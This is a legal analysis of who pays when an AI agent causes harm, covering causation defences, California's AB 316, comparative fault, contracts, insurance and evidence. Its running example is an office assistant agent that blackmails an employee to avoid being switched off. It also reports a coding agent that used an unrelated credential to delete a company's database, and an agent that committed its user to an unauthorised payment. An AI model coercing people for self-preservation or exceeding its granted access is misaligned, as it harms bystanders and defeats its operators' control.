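Courts have largely moved away from that rule. Under section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a careless defendant remains liable for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless, even if a natural force or someone else's independent act helped cause the harm. A defendant who had a duty to guard against a certain kind of act therefore cannot avoid liability because someone committed it.

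New York's highest court applied the same idea in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers with summer jobs at a public school stole chemicals from an unsecured laboratory and left them in bushes, where an eight-year-old boy found them and was burned. The court held that the deliberate theft did not excuse the school authorities, because the risk of theft was a main reason to lock the chemicals up.

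English law can reach a similar result. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders were camping on an island in Poole Harbour, and the officers in charge allegedly went to bed and left them unsupervised. Seven of them took a yacht and damaged another. Although the young men had acted by their own choice, the House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the damaged yacht's owners a duty of care, because the officers' job was to control people who were likely to do this sort of thing.

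The approval screen in the running example exists to catch harmful messages, so a deployer that carelessly left it out cannot call a harmful message a superseding cause. The same applies to a developer that carelessly skipped training against blackmail. The defence could still work if the carelessness concerned a different risk, as when a billing error kept the agent running after the firm had cancelled its subscription.

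Under section 34, the defence depends mostly on whether a reasonable company would have expected coercion, and the published tests now support the employee's argument that it would have.

### Whether software can intervene at all

When a car's brakes fail because the manufacturer was careless, the failure doesn't excuse the manufacturer, because it is how the carelessness injures someone. Ayres and Balkin describe AI programs as agents without intentions, which supports treating the office assistant the same way. A program without intentions makes no free choice that could take the place of the company's.

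The rule in *Watson* also depended on there being somebody else to blame, and the employee cannot sue the agent.

The comparison with brakes is imperfect, because an agent can search a mailbox for secrets. But section 34 applies the same test to natural forces and independent acts, so a court would not have to decide which of the two an agent's choice more closely resembles. The distinction could matter more if the agent belonged to someone else. For example, the office assistant might ask a supplier's agent to speed up a delivery, and the supplier's agent might threaten the employee. The small firm did not choose or configure that agent, so the threat is much closer to a stranger's independent act.

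An employee who sues for an intentional wrong needs the court to treat the agent's threat as intentional. That may seem to help the companies, which can reply that an agent capable of intending a threat can also take the blame for it.

### The phantom agent framework

Gervais and Nay offer a way out of this dilemma in their white paper, which Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics published in May 2026. They call AI systems "phantom agents" because the systems act in ways that affect legal rights but have no legal existence of their own. Their framework separates three questions:

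- **Status:** whether an AI system is a legal person with rights and duties.
- **Attribution:** how the law assigns intent and responsibility for what the system does.
- **Governance:** how liability rules, regulation and insurance manage the risk.

A court can answer the second question without giving the software legal status. In Gervais and Nay's words, the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". The office assistant's threat would be evidence about the companies' design choices and the authority they gave the agent. Attribution also depends on the legal purpose, so a court could treat the threat as intentional in a tort claim but not in a criminal case.

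They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The right-hand column applies them to the example.

| Factor | The office assistant's threat |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Strong, because the firm asked for orders to keep moving and the agent chose blackmail |
| Persistence towards a goal | Unclear from one message, but stronger if the agent had tried other ways to stop the switch-off |
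| Inducing people to rely on it | Weak, because the employee feared the agent and did not rely on it |
| Opacity | Mixed, because logs record what it did but its training is harder to trace |
| Setting | An ordinary office, which is less sensitive than a hospital or a service for children |

The fourth factor could help the employee most. Gervais and Nay think a court may draw an inference against a company that controlled an agent but cannot explain its behaviour. Arguing that the software is inexplicable would then hurt the company's case.

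Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a law firm's commentary on the framework, that the factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test. The factors also don't identify which company should answer for the threat. To decide that, Gervais and Nay look at what each party controlled. Developers control training and objectives, and deployers control safeguards and access. Gervais and Nay argue that if the law gave an AI system's behaviour no legal significance, each of these parties could blame the system's autonomy. This describes the defence fairly, though section 34 would defeat most versions of it without a theory of artificial intention.

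### Whether unpredictability defeats causation

Companies can also argue that an agent is too unpredictable for anyone to prove what caused its behaviour. Herbosch thinks people overstate this problem. The defendant only needs to have been able to foresee the category of harm, which Herbosch considers generally possible for current AI systems. The employee only needs to prove that causation is more likely than not. A bakery's broken sieve is still the cause of a stone in a loaf, even if the bakery could not predict which loaf would contain one.

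Herbosch sees a difficulty in proving that more care would have prevented the harm, since even a well-trained agent sometimes goes wrong. Courts face the same difficulty when a patient dies after a doctor's mistake but might have died anyway. Some courts award compensation for the lost chance of a better outcome.

Such a rule could help or hurt the employee, depending on which training the developer left out. If the developer's only fault was omitting the training that prevented about 32% of misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment, it would owe 32% of $150,000, or $48,000, when it would otherwise probably owe nothing. But if courts reduced every award in this way, a claim for omitting the more effective ethical training would fall from $150,000 to about $130,000.

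Courts mainly use these rules in medical cases. Herbosch suggests extending them to AI or making the company prove that its carelessness did not cause the harm. Either change would give companies a good reason to keep detailed logs, which Herbosch thinks reasonable care may already require.

A developer may also blame a human who was careless later, as Tesla did in a case about a semi-autonomous car crash. In the example, the developer would blame the firm that opened its mailboxes. Herbosch doubts that this defence will help developers much, because enabling someone else's carelessness can itself be a tort, although that theory has critics. Herbosch adds that accepting the defence would encourage developers to design agents that highlight their users' mistakes instead of agents that do less harm.

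Yao is less confident about causation. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user cannot predict which series of steps an agent will take. Yao argues that if neither can foresee how the harm will happen, proximate cause becomes a "legal fiction" that courts apply afterwards.

Yao would look instead for the point at which the agent departed from its assigned task. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to contact people but not to commit him to such a payment. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for an agent changing its own subgoals or taking unvetted steps without checking with the user. Yao compares drift to an employee's "frolic", a departure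 from the job that the employer is not liable for. Yao would also apply strict product liability.

Under this approach, the agent's choice could excuse the small firm from vicarious liability but would shift the claim to the companies that made the product. The office assistant sent the threat without checking with anyone, which suggests drift, although the threat also served the firm's task.

Herbosch has the better argument on blackmail, because researchers have repeatedly produced blackmail by agents and shown that training changes how often it happens. Yao's doubts are more persuasive for conduct that nobody has seen before. The interaction logs that Yao would rely on are useful in either case, since they record what the firm asked for and when the agent started doing something else.

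### California's AB 316

California has barred the simplest version of the defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, stops all three companies in the example from using this defence. The statute would also stop a hobbyist running free software, because it has no exception for small or non-commercial users.

In *AB 316* (2025), California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses found no case in which a defendant had won by arguing that an AI acted on its own. It cited one attempt, by the Canadian airline that blamed its chatbot. The bill's opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet, accepted its purpose but worried that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained.

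Under the final text, the companies would lose one argument but could still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

| Argument | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to send the threat by itself, so the company did not cause the harm | Barred |
| No reasonable company would have expected such a threat | Allowed |
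| The threat would have happened even with better training | Allowed |
| The small firm carelessly gave the agent access to private mail | Allowed |
| The company took reasonable care | Allowed, since a negligence claim still requires carelessness |

It is less clear whether a developer can argue that the threat was so extraordinary that it became a superseding cause. The argument is partly about autonomy, which the statute bars, and partly about foreseeability, which it allows. The most sensible reading is that the developer may present evidence that nobody could have expected the threat, but may not ask to be excused merely because a machine chose it. A court applying section 34 would reach much the same result.

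A company might try to blame its agent by calling it an "entity", since the bill refers to the fault of "any other person or entity". That would revive the airline's argument, which the bill's supporters wanted to prevent.

Lee and colleagues describe the statute as narrow and point out that it does not create strict liability, so a careful company can still win. In practice, the employee benefits because the trial will focus more on what the companies did and knew, and less on whether software can make decisions.

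### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, also rejects the idea that agents are independent actors. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said that nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do (according to Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed an AI system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions.

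His example does not cover spontaneous coercion, because nobody instructed the office assistant to threaten anyone. Brinsa describes a case that fits better. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, had a problem with its login credentials. It found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds. The company had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the credential allowed the deletion and the cloud platform did not require confirmation.

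The better reason to hold a company responsible for what the PocketOS agent did is that people had given the agent the access it used. The company could not be held responsible on the ground that the agent followed its instructions, because the agent broke them. The office assistant likewise chose to make the threat, but it could not have found the secret or sent the message without the access that the small firm and the deployer gave it.

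Ferguson's remarks are not law, and private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. He also dissented in 2024, as a commissioner, from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He thought a provider should be liable for customers' deception only if it knew or had reason to know about the unlawful use. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. So a developer could accept everything Ferguson said in Austin and still argue that it had no reason to expect blackmail.

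### How ordinary people assign the blame

Jurors may give the defence more weight than it has in law. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people judge causation when an AI system does harm. They recruited people from the UK and the US for five online studies, 50 for the first and about 160 for each of the others. Participants read a short story in which a bank hack caused financial losses, then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causation, blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome.

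In the second study, the researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Version of the story | User's causal rating | AI's causal rating | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

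The middle version is closest to spontaneous coercion, because the user sets a harmless goal and the AI chooses a harmful means. Participants saw the AI as the main cause but still gave the user a substantial causation rating. Letting the AI also choose the goal changed the ratings little. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human chose hacking, participants rated the human above 90 for causation and the AI below 30.

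The fourth study added the developer. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped security tests that could have predicted the failure, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants considered the developer about as causal as the AI, although the developer was much further from the hack. Adding the developer significantly reduced ratings of the user but left ratings of the AI largely unchanged. The small firm would therefore have good reason to tell the jury about the developer's choices.

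Participants also gave the developer similar ratings for causation and blame whether it skipped the tests or ran them and ignored the results. This suggests that a developer would gain little sympathy by avoiding tests, but the two stories also differed in another way, because the user ordered the hacking only in the story with the ignored results.

In the fifth study, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78 and the model 69. The user's rating fell to 25, about half what it was when the story described a single AI system. A lawyer for the small firm might therefore describe the office assistant as a model and a product from two different companies. But the participants were rating software, and might have judged the companies behind it differently.

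These results are only a rough guide to a trial. The participants received 75 or 90 pence for a short online task about hacking, whereas jurors would hear days of evidence about a threat, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together. The ratings also did not have to add up to 100, so they are not shares of fault.

A jury that saw the agent as the main cause could not order the agent to pay. The jury might hold the companies responsible for the agent's part, or it might blame them less, and the experiments did not test which it would do. In California, AB 316 would stop the companies' lawyers from arguing that the companies deserve less blame because the agent acted autonomously, but jurors could still reach that conclusion themselves.

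## How the loss is divided and who can be made to pay

If a jury rejects these defences and finds all three companies careless, it must divide the whole $150,000 among them. It might assign 40% of the fault ($60,000) to the developer for skipping the training, 20% ($30,000) to the deployer for leaving out the approval screen, and 40% ($60,000) to the small firm for opening every mailbox. This assumes for now that the employee can sue the firm and that the law compensates every part of the loss.

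### Shares of fault when one company has no money

Lawyers call this division comparative fault. Under the Restatement volume on apportionment, juries weigh each party's conduct, including what it knew of the risk, and how strongly that conduct contributed to the harm. The employee can be assigned a share of the fault too. If the jury found the employee 10% at fault for keeping a secret in a work mailbox, most states would reduce the award to $135,000. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, the same finding would normally defeat a negligence claim.

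Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, each owes the whole sum, and the employee can collect it from whichever is easiest to reach. A company that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, called contribution. If the developer paid the full $150,000, it could claim $30,000 from the deployer and $60,000 from the firm.

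An employee who is not at fault receives $150,000 under either rule if everyone can pay. The table shows what happens if the small firm has no money or insurance, and the other two companies split any shortfall they must cover in proportion to their fault.

| Rule | Employee receives | Developer bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability (Florida, for most negligence claims) | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
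| Joint and several liability | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $120,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint only for a defendant more than 50% responsible (Texas) | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

In California, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses, but each is liable only for its own share of the damages for distress. So the employee collects all $75,000 for lost pay and treatment, but only 60% of the $75,000 for distress.

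The argument for joint liability is that a careless company should bear the missing $60,000 before an innocent employee does. The deployer can fairly object that it was only 20% at fault and might have to pay the whole loss if the developer could not be made to pay either.

Workers' compensation can leave a similar gap even if the firm is rich. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a grape-harvesting machine injured a farm worker, who could not sue his employer. The Supreme Court of California still let the machine's manufacturer subtract the employer's share of fault from the damages for pain and distress. The employee in the example could likewise lose $30,000 of the distress award, which workers' compensation would generally not replace.

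The Singapore working group considered having one company pay the victim first and recover money from the others later. IMDA reports that the group thought of choosing that company by its finances or its closeness to the harm, but expected the choice to be difficult.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), one of two American proposals that would also change the rules, is the model bill for harms below the catastrophe threshold. It would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for a defective AI model. A court would divide the loss among them by considering each one's causal contribution, its part in the defect, its access to information about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. Access to information would count heavily against the developer, and closeness to the harm would count against the small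 firm.

The text of the AI LEAD Act before the U.S. Senate is less clear. A developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm can be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Liability for one's own portion is normally several liability, so a court would have to decide what "jointly" adds. The model bill has a milder version of the same problem, because it makes each company liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause.

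### Yao's framework and two sets of instructions

The percentages above are invented, and a real jury would need reasons for its own. Yao would look for those reasons in the record of what the human and the agent did. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction: pure tool use, in which a person controls each step; collaboration, in which either a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it; and autonomous drift.

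One incident can contain several of these, so Yao asks courts to classify the harmful step itself, using four questions that a log can answer:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting an outsider, without asking for confirmation?

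If the agent used an unauthorised means to reach the human's goal, Yao treats the step as collaboration and applies independent contractor law, under which a client who sets the result but not the methods is generally not liable for the methods. If the agent pursued a new aim of its own, Yao treats the step as drift, and the developer is strictly liable under product liability law. The fourth question determines whether the agent should have stopped to ask, but does not affect the classification.

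The office assistant's threat counts as collaboration if the log shows that the assistant was trying to keep itself running so that orders would keep moving, and as drift if it was trying to keep itself running for its own sake. In either case, Yao would direct most of the claim at the companies that built the assistant.

The small firm operating the agent might tell it to keep orders moving and be polite. Or it might give the agent a persona that never backs down and makes life difficult for anyone who gets in the way, and turn off the approval screen that the deployer supplied. In the second case, the firm has specified part of the method, so it looks less like a contractor's client and more like an employer. Yao also counts a knowing grant of autonomy and any ignored warning signs against the operator.

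Yao thinks a user's general permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover invented accusations against a stranger, so it does not excuse the deployer. Yao would still call the design defective unless the product had given specific warnings, limited the permission or checked again before publishing. The same reasoning should apply to threats.

Yao gives no percentages, so the shares below are again invented. The last three rows assume that the operator cannot pay.

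| | Harmless instructions | Combative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share | 45% | 25% |
| Deployer's share | 40% | 20% |
| Operator's share | 15% | 55% |
| Employee receives under several liability | $127,500 | $67,500 |
| Employee receives under California's rule | $138,750 | $108,750 |
| Employee receives under joint and several liability | $150,000 | $150,000 |

Under several liability, the employee loses $60,000 because the operator behaved worse. This matters in cases like the attack on Scott Shambaugh, where an operator whose agent had a combative persona file may also be a private individual with little money.

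The comparison with contractors rewards operators for not paying attention, because an operator that specifies less controls less and so may owe less. Unlike a human contractor, software also cannot be sued or carry insurance. Yao's rule about knowingly granted autonomy deals with part of this problem, though Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. The framework is a good guide to which evidence matters, but it leaves the jury to choose the numbers.

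### What the contracts move

The companies may have already agreed by contract to divide the loss differently. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer, which in the example is the deployer, "responsible for all activity under its account" and leave the customer to decide where human review is appropriate. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* also makes the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account", including those of people who use the customer's application.

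Anthropic's terms also limit what either side can recover from the other. They exclude indirect losses and cap the rest at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary on a site that tracks such terms, describes a similar 12-month limit.

Suppose the deployer pays its developer $100,000 a year under terms like these. If the deployer has to pay the employee in full, it can try to recover the developer's $60,000 share, which is under the $100,000 cap. If a bad update leads to five such claims in a year, the developer's shares total $300,000, but the deployer can recover at most $100,000. It would recover nothing if an arbitrator treated payments to injured third parties as indirect losses.

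Anthropic and its commercial customers indemnify each other, meaning that each promises to cover some of the other's liability. Anthropic promises to defend customers against outsiders' claims about intellectual property, which do not include blackmail. The customer's promise is broader and covers outsiders' claims related to data that the customer or its users submit, or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. The cap does not apply to either promise.

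A developer with these terms could argue that the employee's claim relates to submitted data, because the agent found the secret in an email. The deployer might then owe the developer's $60,000 as well as its own $30,000. The deployer would reply that the indemnity excludes the claim to the extent that it arises from the developer's own "violations of law". The arbitrator would have to decide whether ordinary negligence counts as one.

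Terms for individual users follow the same pattern. Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all activity under their accounts. People who build customised versions of ChatGPT accept, under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, that "as between you and OpenAI, you are solely responsible" for their configurations and the resulting output. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* describes a change of 30 September 2026 that requires users of OpenAI's autonomous agents to give clear instructions, set limits and monitor the agents, and makes users liable for transactions the agents carry out. A blackmail message may not count as a transaction, but failing to monitor the agent could still breach the terms.

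All these clauses normally bind only the parties to them, as in the phrase "as between you and OpenAI". The employee can therefore sue the developer for the full amount, whatever the deployer signed. The same rule usually prevents the employee from enforcing a usage policy that forbids harassment. An affected person who also has an account with one of the companies is in a weaker position, because the account's terms may send disputes to arbitration.

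Open-source licences have a similar limit. The widely used MIT licence supplies software "as is" and disclaims the developers' liability for any claim, including in tort. But a stranger whom the program threatens never downloaded the code and so never accepted those terms. A volunteer developer's better defence is that giving away code is not a commercial sale, so strict product liability probably does not apply.

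### Proposals to void these clauses

The Future of Life Institute complains that developers routinely use business contracts to shift responsibility to smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. Its product liability bill would void any promise to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill, even if the parties made it before the harm. The deployer would not have to cover the developer's $60,000 but would still owe its own share through contribution. A developer could still agree to indemnify its customers.

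The bill would also void contract terms that waive or limit claims under it, which would probably remove the 12-month cap on the deployer's contribution claim. A developer that lost these protections would presumably raise its prices. That might be an improvement, because the developer would be charging for a risk it is better able to reduce.

The AI LEAD Act's ban on unreasonable limits of liability would also cover terms offered to consumers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The ban does not expressly mention indemnities, so a court would have to decide whether making a customer pay the developer's damages counts as limiting the developer's liability. It would also have to decide whether a cap of one year's fees is unreasonable.

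### What insurance pays for

The victim can collect the small firm's share if an insurer will pay it. Until recently, ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Lyons (2026) describes in *Arising Out of AI?* how this default coverage is ending. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, and in January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

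ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI, which it defines as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". The office assistant fits this definition. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, uses the same definition for claims about a company's products.

| Form | Cover it removes | Claims it could affect |
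|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | An outsider's illness after a threat, or a smear |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A smear, or publication of a private secret |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products cover | An illness claim against the company that sold the agent |

Even without an exclusion, general liability policies are poorly suited to this loss. They normally cover sickness but often not distress alone, and injuries to the firm's own staff fall under workers' compensation and employer's liability insurance instead. They also exclude harm that the policyholder intended, but because no human intended the threat, the firm can argue that it was an accident from its point of view.

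Nobody yet knows how common the exclusions will become. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use them, but in July one of the exclusions' drafters did not know how many insurers had adopted them. No leading court decision had interpreted them. The same article describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which covers almost any use or development of AI. It applies to policies for directors and to policies for professional errors. A software company would normally rely on a professional errors policy if its product failed.

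Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI. But their policies usually require a security event such as a break-in. The office assistant used access that the firm had deliberately given it, so the insurer could say that no such event occurred. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialised cover for risks such as poor model performance, false output and intellectual property claims. None of these categories obviously includes blackmail, so a buyer worried about threats should ask for a policy that explicitly covers them.

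Insurance exclusions can hurt the employee as well as the policyholder. A firm with little cash but a $1 million policy can pay its $60,000 share. If the policy excludes claims involving AI, the firm may be unable to pay, and under several liability the employee bears the unpaid share.

### Who holds the logs

The employee has the threatening message but little else. The developer may have the model's inputs and outputs, the deployer has the settings and approvals, and the firm has the mailbox. Without these records, a jury can't tell whether the firm wrote a combative persona or the agent added it by itself.

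Under Anthropic's commercial terms, what a customer submits and receives is the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may disclose it under a court order and must destroy it promptly if the customer asks, unless the law requires it to be kept. A deployer that learned of the threat could therefore ask for deletion before anyone sued. The employee's lawyer should write to all three companies immediately to give them reason to expect a lawsuit, because a company that can reasonably expect one must preserve relevant evidence.

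Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to a company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. The rule does not require anyone to create logs. Yao would treat missing logs as evidence of a defective design and let courts hold their absence against whoever controlled the logging.

The Future of Life Institute's product bill would require frontier developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of model behaviour for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could draw an adverse inference without proof of bad intent. The bill would not impose this duty on deployers, although the approval records the employee needs may exist only on a deployer's servers.

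### Operators nobody can find

An affected person who doesn't know the operator's name can sue "John Doe" and ask a court to order online services to identify the account holder. Someone attacked as Shambaugh was could start with the site that hosts the code and the companies that sold access to the models, since they may have email addresses or payment records. But courts protect anonymous speakers. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Supreme Court of Delaware required a local politician to produce substantial evidence of defamation before learning who had criticised him online. Many states also allow only a year or two to sue for defamation.

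The operator is harder to identify if they run an open-weight model on a home computer, because no model provider has billing records or usage logs. The operator may also have forgotten that the agent is still running. Leaving it unsupervised is good evidence of negligence, but that evidence helps only if the court can identify the operator.

The product bill would give the victim another defendant by treating any frontier developer whose released weights enabled the harmful deployment as a manufacturer. The developer could not blame a later change to the model if it should have known that the release would make such a change possible. This rule would usually cover the removal of safety training. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody can find the copy that ran.

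A victim who finds the operator may still not be compensated. A hobbyist who owes $60,000 and cannot pay may be able to cancel the debt through bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law preserves debts for "willful and malicious injury", but the US Supreme Court held in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) that the debtor must have intended the injury. An operator whose only fault was leaving an agent unsupervised had no such intention.

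### Developers in other countries

If the developer is foreign, the employee also needs an American court to have authority over it and needs to find assets of the developer's to collect from. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-cutting machine severed four fingers of a worker in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the English manufacturer there, because it had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. A foreign company that puts its model online for anyone to download could make a similar argument.

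The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a US resident to receive legal papers before offering a product in the country. That would make it easier to start a lawsuit but would not provide any money. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill would therefore make the deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed. The deployer could seek reimbursement from the developer, but would have trouble collecting it for the same reasons.

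This rule would be hard on the small firm, which counts as a deployer under the bill. A business that chose a free model from an unreachable foreign company could owe the full $150,000, even if it had been careful. The rule gives businesses a good reason to prefer developers that can pay, but a five-person firm may not know which model its office assistant uses.

The EU's new product liability directive puts this burden on companies in the supply chain instead. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If every liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, member states may pay victims from a compensation scheme, but the directive does not require them to have one.
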